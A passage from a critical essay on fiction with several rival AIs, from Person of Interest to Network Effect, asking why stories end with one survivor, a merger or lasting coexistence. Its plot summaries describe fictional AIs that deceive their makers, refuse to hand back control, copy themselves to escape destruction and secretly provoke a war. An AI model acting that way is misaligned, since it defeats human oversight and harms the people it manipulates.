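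Finch still hesitates, since the password will kill the Machine too. The Machine has been showing him simulations of a world in which he never built it. Some of his friends' lives go better there and some go worse, but Samaritan still exists, with nobody to oppose it. The Machine also admits that it has known the password all along and could have imitated his voice. It leaves the choice to him, the same position it took in the argument with Gabriel, and Finch says the password.

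In the finale, "return 0", Samaritan has a backup in a vault at the Federal Reserve. Finch and Reese infect that too, but Samaritan sends a compressed copy of itself to a satellite through an antenna on a Manhattan rooftop. The only way to stop it is to send a copy of the Machine after it. A cruise missile is heading for the building, so whoever sends the copy will die. Finch intends to go, but Reese and the Machine trick him into climbing the wrong building. Reese holds off Samaritan's gunmen until the upload is complete, and the missile kills him.

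The two copies then fight in orbit, and the Machine's copy wins. The virus destroys both originals on the ground. A week later, the surviving copy returns to Earth and rings a payphone as Shaw walks past.

The duel ends in victory rather than mutual destruction because the Machine's copy carries on the original's work. After two seasons of rivalry, the Machine is the only AI left.

The audience learns less about the decisive fight, in orbit, than about any other part of the war. The writers hardly explain how the Machine wins there after losing ten billion times on a laptop. The most likely reason is that Finch has stopped restraining it. Samaritan's copy may also be weaker than the original, since it had to compress itself to escape.

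### Five other duels

The fight in Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) depends even more on human agents than the one in *Person of Interest*. A world government called Unity has handed its decisions to a computer, Vulcan 3, which has replaced the older Vulcan 2. A popular movement, the Healers, wants to overthrow the machines. Vulcan 2 advises Unity's director to keep all news of the Healers from Vulcan 3, but Vulcan 3 works out that somebody is hiding something, builds flying weapons and destroys Vulcan 2. William Barris, a Unity official, then joins the Healers and destroys Vulcan 3. He later realises that Vulcan 2 had secretly started the Healers to bring down its successor, so the rebels had unknowingly been fighting for one computer against the other.

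In Roger Zelazny's story "For a Breath I Tarry" (1966), humans are extinct, so the rival machines have no people to recruit. Solcom, a machine in orbit, has orders to rebuild the Earth. Divcom, its underground backup, is to take over only if Solcom is damaged beyond repair. Divcom wakes up when Solcom is damaged, and refuses to give the job back after Solcom repairs itself. For thousands of years each machine obstructs the other's rebuilding, although both have the same instructions. Frost, a powerful machine that Solcom made, is more interested in what it was like to be human. Divcom's agent gives him access to the books humans left behind, on condition that Frost will serve Divcom if he fails to become a man. Frost eventually moves his mind into a human body. Because Solcom and Divcom were both built to serve people, he now has the authority to settle their dispute, and neither has to destroy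 the other.

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), a Marvel superhero film, the inventor Tony Stark creates Ultron, an AI meant to defend the planet, but it decides that peace requires wiping out humanity. Ultron first attacks JARVIS, Stark's AI assistant, and appears to destroy it. But JARVIS has scattered itself across the internet, where it keeps changing the codes for nuclear missiles so that Ultron can't launch them. Ultron has a scientist grow it a better body and starts copying its mind across, but Stark's friends steal the body before the copying is finished. Stark then loads JARVIS into the body, and the being that wakes up, Vision, says it is neither JARVIS nor Ultron. Vision shuts Ultron out of the internet and, after a quiet conversation, destroys its last robot body. Vision wins the duel, but it is partly a fusion of the two rivals, because it combines JARVIS with a body that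 Ultron designed for itself.

*Terminator Zero* (2024), an animated Netflix series, takes place around 29 August 1997, the day when Skynet, the American military AI of the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war. Malcolm Lee, a scientist in Tokyo, has built an AI called Kokoro in the hope that it can protect people from Skynet, but first he has to persuade it that people are worth protecting. They argue about this for much of the series, while a killer robot from the future hunts his family. Malcolm switches Kokoro on, and it shields Japan from Skynet's missiles. It also takes control of Tokyo's service robots and turns them on the public, so the Japanese may have exchanged one danger for another. Both AIs are still running when the season ends. Netflix then cancelled the series, so neither AI ever defeats or absorbs the other, though that ending was probably not planned.

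*M3GAN 2.0* (2025) combines most of the possible endings in its last few minutes. M3GAN, a robot doll that murdered several people in an earlier film, has to stop AMELIA, a military android built from her stolen design. AMELIA wants to merge with an AI that a company has kept locked in a vault since the 1980s. M3GAN prevents the fusion by setting off an electromagnetic pulse that destroys all three of them, but her maker later finds that she left a backup. As in *Person of Interest*, the hero makes a fatal sacrifice but survives as a copy.

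### What the duels have in common

| Story | Rivals | What they disagree about | Who acts for them | AIs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vulcan's Hammer* | Vulcan 2 and Vulcan 3 | Which of them should survive | The Healers, Unity's officials and flying weapons | None |
| "For a Breath I Tarry" | Solcom and Divcom | Which of them is in command | Other machines | Both rivals |
| *Person of Interest* | The Machine and Samaritan | How far to control people | Two networks of human agents | The Machine, as a copy |
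| *Age of Ultron* | JARVIS, later Vision, and Ultron | Whether humanity should live | Superheroes and robot bodies | Vision |
| *Terminator Zero* | Kokoro and Skynet | Whether people deserve protection | Malcolm Lee and robots | Both rivals |
| *M3GAN 2.0* | M3GAN and AMELIA | Whether people or machines come first | M3GAN's human family, for M3GAN | M3GAN, as a backup |

The rivals usually have the same kind of power, but they are seldom equally strong. In *Vulcan's Hammer*, *Person of Interest*, *Age of Ultron* and *M3GAN 2.0*, an older AI faces a newer one that is built to do more. Readers or viewers are likely to prefer the older AI, though Vulcan 2 does little to earn that preference. The favoured AI is therefore an underdog, but it is still the only thing in the story that could plausibly stop its rival. In *Person of Interest*, for example, a soldier with a rifle has no chance against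 Samaritan alone but can help the Machine fight it.

The rival AIs in the films and television series often have opposed moral codes. Samaritan, Ultron, Skynet and AMELIA all treat human lives as expendable, while the AI on the other side has learned not to or is trying to learn. Dick's and Zelazny's stories lack this contrast. Vulcan 2 and Vulcan 3 are both willing to use and discard people, and Solcom and Divcom agree on everything except who should give the orders. These stories suggest that a duel needs only two AIs claiming the same position, and that the moral difference is there to show the audience whom to support.

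Human agents make a fight between AIs visible, since no one can see two programs attacking each other over a network. They also give the weaker side a chance, because people can enter a vault or carry a briefcase past an enemy that controls every camera. But agents can die for the AI they serve, as Reese and Root do for the Machine and Greer does for Samaritan. Finch spends years teaching the Machine not to treat people as chess pieces, and it still sends Reese, one of its best friends, to a rooftop that a missile is about to hit. The Machine differs from Vulcan 2 because Reese knows about the missile and agrees to go, while the Healers don't know which machine they are serving.

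The last common part, a single decisive encounter, is the hardest to arrange. An AI that can copy itself can't be killed in any one place. Samaritan survives the loss of Fort Meade and then the Federal Reserve, and Ultron moves between hundreds of robot bodies. Before either can lose, the writers have to take away its hiding places. Finch's virus clears Samaritan off the Earth's computers, leaving one copy on one satellite. Vision shuts Ultron out of the internet, so Ultron's survival comes to depend on one damaged robot in a wood. Dick avoids the problem by putting Vulcan 3 in a single underground fortress.

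The fighting continues as long as the AIs keep their hiding places. Solcom stays in orbit and Divcom stays underground, each out of the other's reach, and their war lasts longer than human civilisation did.

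## How common are these endings, and which stories avoid them?

Nobody seems to have counted how often stories with several AIs end with only one left. The closest attempt is Christopher Noessel's *Untold AI* (2018), a blog series surveying AI in film and television. It probably gives the label "Multiple AIs balance" to only three titles, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *Person of Interest* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and none of them ends with its rival AIs in balance.

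This suggests that separate AIs rarely continue to coexist on screen, at least when they are powerful. But Noessel was studying something else, so his survey is weak evidence about endings.

### How Noessel tagged the stories

Noessel wanted to know which AI stories people should be telling but aren't. In autumn 2017 he ran a workshop at a retreat in Norway, where participants wrote down every AI they could think of from film and television and grouped them by theme. He later added titles from a Wikipedia list and a few from IMDb. His published list has 119 entries, from *Metropolis* (1927) to the films of 2017.

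He then went through the list himself, asking what each story implied that people should do about AI now. He called the answers "takeaways" and added a new one whenever a story suggested it. One title could have several. His example of a story implying that AI will simply be evil is *Demon Seed*, a 1977 film about a computer that imprisons a woman in her own house.

He ended up with 35 takeaways, which *Untold AI* ranks by how often they occur. The most common is that AI will be a useful servant, followed by evil people using AI for evil ends, and then AI trying to subjugate humanity. The 24th is "Multiple AIs balance", meaning that several AIs keep each other in check so that none is an overwhelming threat.

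The written ranking has no counts, so the figure of three titles is an inference from a passage about which takeaways tend to occur together. Noessel mentions *Colossus* and *Person of Interest* there, then calls *Age of Ultron* "the other multiples tale", which suggests there are no more. Three titles would be about 2.5% of the list.

The few titles that carry the tag averaged 85% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, the fifth-highest average for any takeaway, so bad reviews probably don't explain why there are so few.

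### Three stories about balance that end without it

*Colossus* is the oddest of the three, because its two machines unite. In a mock awards ceremony for films that stick to the science, *Untold AI video* (Noessel, 2020) describes the merger but still praises the film for showing that AIs can balance each other "at least for a while". Even this qualified praise is generous, because Colossus and Guardian never restrain each other during their short time as separate machines.

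The tag suits *Person of Interest* and *Age of Ultron* better. The Machine holds Samaritan back for two seasons, and JARVIS keeps Ultron away from the nuclear missiles. But both stories end when one side destroys the other.

The mismatch arises because Noessel recorded lessons, and a story's ending can contradict a lesson from its middle. He also tried to match the lessons with AI researchers' recommendations. In his final tally, their call to build AIs that balance each other is among the ideas he thinks screen stories have left out altogether.

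The survey has other limits. One person assigned all the tags, so we can't tell how often a second viewer would have disagreed. Noessel calls the takeaways "wholly debateable" and the work more of a craft than a science. He gives a whole television series one line but the *Terminator* and *Transformers* films five lines each. He also leaves out books and games, which matters a lot here because most of the exceptions are in print.

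The right comparison group for the three titles is also unclear. A duel between AIs requires at least two of them, which rules out most of the 119 entries. Noessel says that having several AIs matters only when they are super AIs, meaning AIs vastly cleverer than people, and he doubts that one has ever been properly shown on screen. The three titles might therefore be a large share of the few that qualify.

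Stories in which several AIs remain separate are common if weaker AIs count. Noessel has a separate takeaway for stories in which AIs are ordinary citizens, and illustrates it with Twiki and Doctor Theopolis, two regular characters in *Buck Rogers in the 25th Century*. C-3PO and R2-D2 in *Star Wars* also have different jobs, bicker constantly, and are still separate at the end. Viewers don't expect them to merge or fight to the death, presumably because neither is powerful enough to rule. Such endings seem rare only in stories whose AIs are strong enough to rule people or destroy each other.

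### Sixteen endings

The works in this table all have several AIs whose relations matter to the plot.

| Work | Year | Medium | AI systems | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Second Variety" | 1953 | Short story | At least four kinds of robot | Lasting plurality, with a duel likely |
| "Autofac" | 1955 | Short story | A network of factories | Lasting plurality, after a war |
| *Vulcan's Hammer* | 1960 | Novel | Two | Duel without a victor |
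| "For a Breath I Tarry" | 1966 | Short story | Two rivals, and Frost | Lasting plurality |
| *Colossus* | 1966 and 1970 | Novel and film | Two | Fusion |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | 1967 | Short story | Three | Fusion |
| *Software* | 1982 | Novel | A whole society | Lasting plurality |
| *Neuromancer* | 1984 | Novel | Two | Fusion |
| *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion* | 1989 and 1990 | Novels | Three main factions | Lasting plurality, as the sequels reveal |
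| *Excession* | 1996 | Novel | Dozens | Lasting plurality |
| *Deus Ex* | 2000 | Computer game | Two | Fusion |
| *Person of Interest* | 2011–2016 | Television series | Two | Duel with a victor |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | 2015 | Film | Two, then a third | Duel with a victor |
| *Network Effect* | 2020 | Novel | Several | Lasting plurality |
| *Terminator Zero* | 2024 | Television series | Two | Lasting plurality, after a cancellation |
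| *M3GAN 2.0* | 2025 | Film | Three | Duel with a victor |

The works listed here were selected individually, so they cannot show how common each ending is. Half of them end in lasting plurality, but only because half were included as exceptions. To measure the rate, a researcher would have to start from a list compiled without regard to endings, keep the stories with two or more powerful AIs, and have at least two people classify each ending independently. Noessel's 119 entries would be a reasonable starting list for film and television.

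The table shows how much a survey of films and television can miss, since seven of the eight exceptions are novels or short stories. The eighth, *Terminator Zero*, is probably an exception because it was cancelled.

### Dick's factories

Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) stops just as a duel seems about to begin. America and its allies are fighting the Soviet Union and have built small robots called claws that kill anything alive. The automatic underground factories that make the claws have started to design new models without human help. Some of these look like people, including a wounded soldier and a small boy called David who carries a teddy bear. The survivors know of another type, the Second Variety, but don't know what it looks like.

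An American officer, Major Hendricks, crosses the lines and falls in with two soldiers from the other side and a young woman called Tasso. One of the soldiers, Klaus, kills the other, wrongly suspecting that he is a machine. Tasso later shoots Klaus, who really is one. Hendricks is injured, so he lets her take the only seat in his rocket and tells her how to find the secret base on the Moon. Then he finds a metal plate inside Klaus's broken body that identifies him as the Fourth Variety. When a line of identical Tassos comes towards him through the ash, it is clear that Tasso is the Second Variety and that he has sent her to the last safe place people have.

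His final thought is about the bomb on the Tassos' belts. Their variety designed it to destroy the other varieties, so the machines have begun making weapons against each other, and this makes him feel a little better.

The varieties come from the same line of claws, but the bomb shows that their aims have already diverged. They still have a common enemy, and a David and a Wounded Soldier are walking with the Tassos when they reach Hendricks. That alliance may end soon after the human race does. Several kinds of machine remain mainly because Dick ends the story before they fight. Readers probably won't mind the missing battle, because they have spent the story trying to work out who is human, which Dick described as his grand theme. The rivalry between the machines is the last surprise and takes up only a few lines.

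In Dick's "Autofac" (1955), the machines fight and survive. After a world war, a network of automatic factories keeps supplying people with everything they need, but it is using up the planet's remaining raw materials and won't return control of production to people. A group of survivors gets one factory's attention by complaining that its milk is "pizzled", a made-up word. The factory sends a machine to find out what they mean, but the talks fail.

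The survivors then pile up tungsten, which the factories are short of, where collecting machines from two factories will find it. The machines fight over the heap, and the factories go to war. People get the independence they wanted, but the deliveries stop and life becomes much harder. When some survivors explore the ruins of their local factory, they find it still working deep underground. It is firing metal seeds into the air, each containing the machinery to build a small new factory. One character supposes that some of the seeds may be leaving the Earth.

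These factories have the same design and the same orders, but each needs ore for its own district, so a shortage is enough to set them against each other. There continue to be several of them because they can reproduce faster than they can destroy each other, or at least faster than people can stop them. Dick holds the reader's attention with the human survivors' schemes, which are clever and more or less work, but each leaves them with a new problem.

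Noessel's survey includes the television version of "Autofac", an episode of *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*. He describes a tribe freeing itself from a single corporate AI that has evolved to maximise sales. The adaptation drops the war between factories, leaving one system instead of several. One adaptation proves little, but the change would make sense for a one-hour drama, where a single opponent is easier to explain.

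### Machines that refuse to merge

Rudy Rucker's novel *Software* (1982) is about an attempted fusion. The computer scientist Cobb Anderson gave robots free will, and these robots, called boppers, now have their own society on the Moon. The big boppers, which are massive stationary computers, want to merge every robot mind into their own processors. Most of the little boppers, which are mobile, want to stay as they are. The dispute becomes a civil war. The publisher's description on Goodreads adds that the big boppers would eventually absorb every human as well.

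HiLobrow's *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (14)*, an essay on Rucker's novel, treats divisions among the boppers as inevitable after they leave Earth, even with people more than 200,000 miles away. Rucker traces these divisions to how boppers reproduce. Anderson wanted his robots to evolve, so they have to keep making new versions of themselves, and natural selection works on the results. A population built to vary is unlikely to become one mind, because it will keep producing robots who disagree with merging, and some of them will fight.

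Much of *Software* follows Anderson, who is old, broke and needs a new heart. The boppers offer him immortality. A big bopper will slice up his brain, record the pattern and run it in a robot body. Ralph Numbers, one of the first robots Anderson built, thinks this is a kindness. The big boppers make the little ones a similar offer, to give up their bodies and go on as software in a larger machine. Rucker's drama comes from the doubt about whether the person who wakes up would still be Anderson, and the same doubt explains why a little bopper might prefer war to absorption.

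In the sequel, *Wetware* (1988), the grand merger hasn't happened and the boppers are still plotting as individuals. They neither duel nor fuse with one another, because a third party, a human corporation, kills them with an engineered mould.

The TechnoCore in Dan Simmons's novels *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) also contains a party that wants one supreme mind. The TechnoCore is a community of AIs that broke away from human control centuries earlier. It now advises the government of a human civilisation spread over many planets and supplies the portals that let people step from one planet to another.

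It has three main factions. The Stables want to go on living alongside people, while the Volatiles think humanity has become a danger and should be eliminated. The Ultimates care mainly about building an Ultimate Intelligence, a godlike successor to every existing AI, and will sacrifice almost anything for it. The other factions have reason to be wary of that project, since such a successor would presumably have little use for earlier AIs.

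The three factions disagree so deeply about people that no settlement would satisfy them all. They also share hidden infrastructure, which makes open war risky. So they work through schemes and proxies, and one faction may protect a person whom another is trying to kill. For much of the two books, human characters treat the TechnoCore as one agent and can't understand why it keeps contradicting itself.

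Simmons doesn't give the factions a decisive battle. He tells most of the first book through the stories of seven pilgrims on their way to meet the Shrike, a metal monster covered in blades, and the second book gradually explains which faction wanted what. Both novels do involve a duel, a far-future war between the machines' god and a human one, but it happens almost entirely offstage. At the end of *The Fall of Hyperion*, the human leader has the portals destroyed, which seems to kill the TechnoCore too. The two later novels reveal that it survived and that its factions are still quarrelling.

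### A conspiracy among equals

The Minds in Iain M. Banks's *Excession* (1996) are AIs that run the ships and artificial worlds of the Culture, a rich society with no money and very little government. They have far more power than Colossus or Samaritan, but hardly any of them want to rule. When a black sphere appears in space, apparently made by someone far more advanced than the Culture, a committee of senior Minds takes charge of the response.

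Some Minds have long thought the Culture too patient with the Affront, a species that enjoys cruelty, and they see the crisis as a chance to start a war that will end the cruelty. They secretly arrange for the Affront to capture a store of old Culture warships, expecting it to attack and give the Culture an excuse to crush it. Other Minds notice that something is wrong and begin to compare notes in private.

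The two groups never fight a final battle. The war is short, the sphere leaves, and a ship called the *Sleeper Service*, after decades of pretending to be a harmless eccentric, turns out to have built an enormous secret fleet. At least one of the ships in the plot is destroyed, but most Minds on both sides carry on, some with badly damaged reputations.

The Minds remain plural largely because of reputation. They are too numerous and too evenly matched for one of them to defeat the rest, and merging would solve none of their problems. They also broadly agree on how to live, so a conspirator has to hide from its friends as well as its victims. They usually punish misconduct with contempt. The *Grey Area*, a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission, is shunned by the others, who call it by an obscene nickname. A Mind that can't stand the company can also leave, as the *Sleeper Service*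 appears to have done.

Banks replaces the fight with detective work. Much of the book consists of messages between ships, and the reader has to work out from tone and timing which ships are lying. The ships' humor helps, and there is also a human story about two former lovers, one of whom lives aboard the *Sleeper Service*, who have been unable to forgive each other for forty years.

The many AIs in *Excession* coexist stably and are mostly friendly, but this doesn't protect outsiders very well. Although the Affront deserves little sympathy, a handful of AIs decide among themselves to trick the whole species into a war, and their colleagues find out too late to prevent it.

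### Stories of the 2020s

Noessel's list stops too early to help with recent fiction. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, an essay mainly about short fiction of the preceding decade, Walton argues that most writers are still asking twentieth-century questions about AI, such as whether a machine can be conscious, whether people can love one and whether our creations will rise up against us. Walton complains that this fiction ignores how real AI works. These questions are also all about people and machines, and leave out what machines might want from each other.

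Walton mentions two stories that come closer. In Annalee Newitz's "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto", which Walton dates to 2020, a robot visits automated workplaces, frees the machines there and tries, mostly without success, to recruit them to a rebellion. Walton reads it as a satire on a strident kind of left-wing politics. The joke depends on there being several robots who can think for themselves and so may not want to join. In A. E. Currie's novel *Death Ray* (2022), three AIs are based in different ways on the same dead man, Ray Creek. Readers tend to treat an AI modelled on a person as that person, which is harder when there are three. Currie's premise is nearly the reverse of *Neuromancer*'s, because one mind gives rise to several.

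The clearest recent case of lasting plurality is probably Martha Wells's *Network Effect* (2020), which won both the Hugo and Nebula awards for best novel. Its narrator is a security robot, part machine and part cloned tissue, that has hacked the device its owners used to control it. It calls itself Murderbot, though it would rather watch serials than hurt anybody. Its friend ART is the AI of a university research ship, and is much more powerful and extremely rude. (The name is Murderbot's, and the first two letters stand for "asshole research".)

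The two AIs have different makers and loyalties, and they have a real reason to quarrel. Hostile forces have taken ART's crew, and ART has Murderbot kidnapped to help get them back, which also puts Murderbot's human friends in danger. Murderbot is furious when it finds out. An older story might have turned this into a duel, which ART would certainly have won. Instead, Murderbot sulks and refuses to talk to ART, while the humans try to get them to discuss their feelings.

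Murderbot and ART do combine their abilities at one point, but this produces an additional agent. With ART's help, Murderbot copies itself as malware that can enter the enemy's systems. The copy soon has its own opinions. It persuades another security robot to help, shows it how to break free of its controls, and then dies in the rescue. The freed robot, known as Three, doesn't know what it wants to do next.

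Murderbot and ART stay separate because each needs something from the other. ART can't walk into a building, and it enjoys serials more when it can follow Murderbot's reactions to them. Murderbot has nowhere it quite belongs, and at the end ART invites it to join the crew. Wells's book has plenty of gunfights, but they are against other enemies. The suspense between the two AIs is about whether Murderbot will forgive ART, and a victory for either would spoil that suspense.

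## Why do writers end with one winner or one merged mind?

Jonathan Nolan created *Person of Interest*, which ends with the Machine as the only AI left, but he thought a world with many AIs was more likely. In *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, a Gizmodo interview from the end of the third season, two years before the series finished, he says that new forms of life seldom converge and that he sees no reason why AI should. He expected something like a "pantheon" of competing intelligences that would use people against each other.

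So at least one writer chose this kind of ending without believing in it. Others may have thought it realistic, and whether it is depends on whether rival AIs would have reason to fight or merge. Critics and the writers themselves suggest several other causes, and we can look for signs of each in the sixteen works listed in the previous section. The table below regroups those works, counting *Colossus* as both a novel and a film.

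| Group | Works | Duel or fusion | Lasting plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival AIs | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Three or more AIs | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Up to 1991 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| After 1991 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Short stories | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Novels | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Films | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Television series | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Computer games | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The totals still don't measure how common each ending is. Comparisons between groups are only slightly more reliable, because nearly all the exceptions come from print.

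### What the makers say they were doing

William Gibson wrote *Neuromancer* because the editor Terry Carr asked him for a novel four or five years before he felt ready to write one. He told McCaffery in *An Interview with William Gibson* that he worked in "blind animal panic", afraid of losing the reader's attention, and tried to put a hook on every page. He also wanted a familiar plot as a safety net, so he used the one about a ruined criminal who gets a last big job. He rewrote the first two-thirds a dozen times, partly to hide the shabbier coincidences. He had no clear idea of the ending "except they had to score big".

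That remark largely explains the fusion. A robbery needs something to steal, and Case's crew is really after the union of Wintermute and Neuromancer. With that plot, a last chapter with two separate AIs would have meant that the robbery had failed. Gibson didn't need any opinion about what real AIs would do. In The Paris Review's *The Art of Fiction No. 211*, he says that he plans nothing beyond the opening sentence, and that working this way leaves him with little theoretical reason for why a story ends as it does. Writers don't always remember accurately how they wrote a book, but he told both interviewers much the same thing.

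Nolan and his fellow showrunner, Greg Plageman, planned further ahead. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, Nolan says they had talked from the beginning about needing an endgame. Plageman says there that they wanted two AIs because people were arguing about whether an AI would have a sense of morality and nobody knew, so it seemed interesting to create one that did and one that perhaps didn't.

A story needs only two AIs to show both answers to a yes-or-no question. Nolan warned that the contrast would be more complicated than a good AI against an evil one, but viewers who have watched two AIs compete for two seasons will probably expect to learn which one wins. After the series ended, Plageman told Fowler and Goldman (2016) that the writers knew they had to settle the fates of both Samaritan and the Machine.

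### The need for an ending

In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), the critic Frank Kermode gave the best-known account of why readers want a settled ending. He argued that people live in the middle of events, without seeing how everything began or will finish, and use stories to give time a shape. His example is a clock, which repeats the same sound, though we hear "tick" and then "tock". The second sound turns the gap between them into an interval with a beginning and an end, as a plot does for a longer stretch of time.

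If stories end with one AI because they need closure, their AIs should stay separate while the story continues and be reduced to one when it ends. A sequel should then have several again. Several of the works fit this pattern. *Person of Interest* kept two AIs going until its last few episodes. Gibson ended *Neuromancer* by saying that Case never saw Molly again, to stop himself from writing a sequel. When he wrote two anyway, he began by breaking the merged mind into pieces. Dan Simmons brought back the apparently dead TechnoCore when he returned to the world of *Hyperion*. *Terminator Zero* still has two AIs because Netflix cancelled it before the story was finished.

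Even the Machine's victory may not be final. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets, Including Cut 'Reunion' Scene* (2016), Plageman says the premise would let the series return to see whether an artificial superintelligence had re-emerged.

But *Excession* and *Network Effect* have satisfying endings with several AIs remaining. By the last page, readers know which ships were lying in *Excession* and whether Murderbot will forgive ART in *Network Effect*. Kermode also thought that readers like to reach an ending by a route they hadn't foreseen. Dick provides such a route in "Second Variety" with a bomb on a belt, and the war between the machines is still to come when the story ends. A story has to answer its main question, but the number of AIs has to fall only if that question is which of them will win or whether they will unite. The need for closure therefore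 doesn't explain why writers so often choose those two questions.

### Room for only so many minds

Part of the reason may be that the characters in a novel compete for the reader's limited attention, as the literary scholar Alex Woloch argues in *The One vs. the Many* (2003). Any of the five Bennet sisters in *Pride and Prejudice* could have had a novel of her own, but Jane Austen gives most of the space to Elizabeth and reduces some of the others to types. Woloch uses the term "character-space" for the room each character gets, and "character-system" for the way that room is divided among them.

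AIs take a lot of work to establish as characters because they have no faces and their motives need explaining. A writer who also has human characters to write will probably develop only one or two AIs and leave any others as a crowd, like the machines in "Second Variety" and "Autofac."

The first two rows of the table fit this quite well. Six of the eight stories with two rivals end in a duel or a fusion, compared with two of the eight with three or more AIs. If the number of AIs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in fifteen. The gap shrinks if *Network Effect*, where only two AIs matter much, is counted as a two-rival story. Another, more mundane reason for the gap is that a story with two AIs needs only one death to leave a single survivor, whereas *Excession* would need dozens.

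Woloch's argument also explains why one AI can matter more than its rival. In TV Insider's *The 'Person of Interest' Bosses on the Series Finale's Farewells*, Nolan says that if the arc of the series belongs to anyone, it belongs to the Machine, which learns to use its powers gracefully. Samaritan has no comparable arc and serves mainly as an enemy. Nolan also liked the idea of other intelligences emerging in quiet places and wondered whether Samaritan would destroy them early or cultivate them, but the series never gives a third AI a lasting part.

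Most minor characters in novels don't die. They marry, move away or just stop appearing. So limited attention can explain why a story ends focused on one AI, but not why the other has to stop existing.

### Stories about persons and stories about institutions

In *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones* (2019), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci separates psychological stories, which explain events by the personalities of a few people, from sociological ones, which explain them by the institutions, incentives and norms that shape what everybody does. She thinks Hollywood mostly knows how to tell the psychological kind.

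Her main example is *Game of Thrones*, a television series about noble families fighting over a throne. Ned Stark, apparently its hero, dies at the end of the first season, but the story continues because the forces that killed him are still there. Another example is *The Wire*, a crime series about Baltimore in which each season focuses on an institution more than on a person. Tufekci writes in Scientific American that a sociological story lets us put ourselves in any character's place and imagine making similar choices. A psychological story gives us a hero to cheer and a villain to hate.

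Whether a story is about institutions or persons doesn't reliably predict whether its AIs stay separate. It seems that stories about institutions should keep several AIs, since removing one wouldn't remove the incentives that made it dangerous, while stories about persons should end when the hero beats the villain. "Autofac" fits this pattern because any factory short of ore would have fought, and *Excession* fits too, with its gossip and reputations. But the AIs also stay separate in *Network Effect* and "For a Breath I Tarry", which are personal stories, and *Vulcan's Hammer*, which is full of bureaucrats, ends with both computers destroyed.

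*Person of Interest* also fits the theory poorly. Tufekci treats a willingness to kill main characters as a clue that a series is telling a sociological story. Plageman said in Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 4* (2014) that nobody was safe but the dog, because he didn't want the show to become predictable comfort food. The series killed several regulars and dealt at length with how governments come to accept mass surveillance, but it still ended in a duel.

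A more basic difficulty is that Tufekci is writing about how to tell a story, and either method can lead to the same ending. She believes the makers of *Game of Thrones* got their ending, in which a liberator becomes a mass murderer, from the original novelist. She thinks the ending would have been riveting as a study of how power corrupts, but became ridiculous when they attributed the change to a sudden impulse and bad genes. *Colossus* reaches its fusion by sociological means, since the two machines unite as a result of choices that most governments would make in the same position.

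Her distinction probably does describe a habit that makes duels easy to write. If a writer places the danger in Samaritan's character, destroying Samaritan looks like a solution, but it wouldn't stop an intelligence agency from ordering another such machine if the danger lies in whatever led the agency to want one.

### Opposites and unions

In "The Structural Study of Myth" (1955), the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued that myths deal with contradictions people can't resolve, such as the one between life and death, by replacing them with milder oppositions that allow something in between. Hunting falls between farming, which sustains life, and war, which takes it, because hunting takes life in order to sustain it. Ravens and coyotes fall between grazing animals and predators because they eat meat that they usually haven't killed. He used this to explain why the trickster in many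 Native American myths is a raven or a coyote.

*Neuromancer* fits his account closely, because its merger resolves an opposition. One AI can act but has no stable personality, the other has a personality but no wish to act, and the mind that replaces them has both. Vision, made from JARVIS and a body that Ultron designed, is a similar case. But Colossus and Guardian are nearly twins, and so are the three machines that become AM, so their mergers have no opposition to resolve. Duels don't fit his account at all, because one side wins and the two are never reconciled.

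The best mediator in any of these stories is Frost, in "For a Breath I Tarry", who is part machine and part man and can settle the quarrel between Solcom and Divcom. Both survive, which is closer to Lévi-Strauss's idea of mediation than a fusion would be, since his raven mediates between cows and wolves without replacing either. His theory gives a reason for starting with a pair but little reason for ending with a single mind.

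Religion offers more direct images of many becoming one. Mystics of several faiths have described the soul's union with God. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected human minds to converge on what he called the Omega Point. Simmons borrows from Teilhard in the *Hyperion* novels, and Brown's "Answer" is a joke about the same hope. In *Neuromancer*, Case asks the merged mind whether it is God.

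If such images produced the fusions, religious language should be more common in fusion stories than in others, and it doesn't seem to be. The TechnoCore is trying to build a god and stays divided. The voodoo gods of *Count Zero* are left over from a failed fusion. Nolan, whose series ends in a duel, called Samaritan "an angry God" and the future a pantheon. Some religions have one god and others have many, so writers can use religious language for any of these endings.

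### The Cold War

*Colossus* came out when two nuclear powers were threatening to destroy each other, and in the story each has a computer. Later writers may have copied the arrangement, or the standoff may have made any contest between two powers look unstable. If so, the pattern should have weakened after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

Duels and fusions did not become less common after the Cold War. They make up four of the nine works up to 1991 and four of the seven after it. Pairs of rivals are no rarer either, with four in each period. The older works also fit a world of two blocs only loosely. AM comes from three countries, both computers in *Vulcan's Hammer* belong to a single world government, and Wintermute and Neuromancer belong to one family.

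Writers did change which of the two endings they used. Three of the four fusions date from before 1991, while all three duels with a victor came later. If those three victories had been distributed at random among the eight duels and fusions, the chance of all three coming after 1991 would have been one in fourteen. Perhaps writers living with the threat of nuclear war found it hard to imagine anyone winning, and writers who had watched one superpower collapse may have found it easier. This is a guess made after looking at the table, and it would have to be checked on other stories.

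Dates may also be too crude a test, because writers kept using the Cold War after it ended. In 2014 Plageman described the fourth season of *Person of Interest* as a cold war between two AIs and compared their agents to American and Soviet ones. He told TV Guide that the writers had always talked about the season that way. Greer, Samaritan's champion, is a veteran of the real Cold War who has concluded that humans make terrible rulers.

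But Plageman took the operatives and guerrilla tactics from history, not the outcome. The two superpowers never fought each other directly, and one fell apart from within. If the series had followed that history to the end, Samaritan would have decayed while the Machine waited.

### Length, and the difference between page and screen

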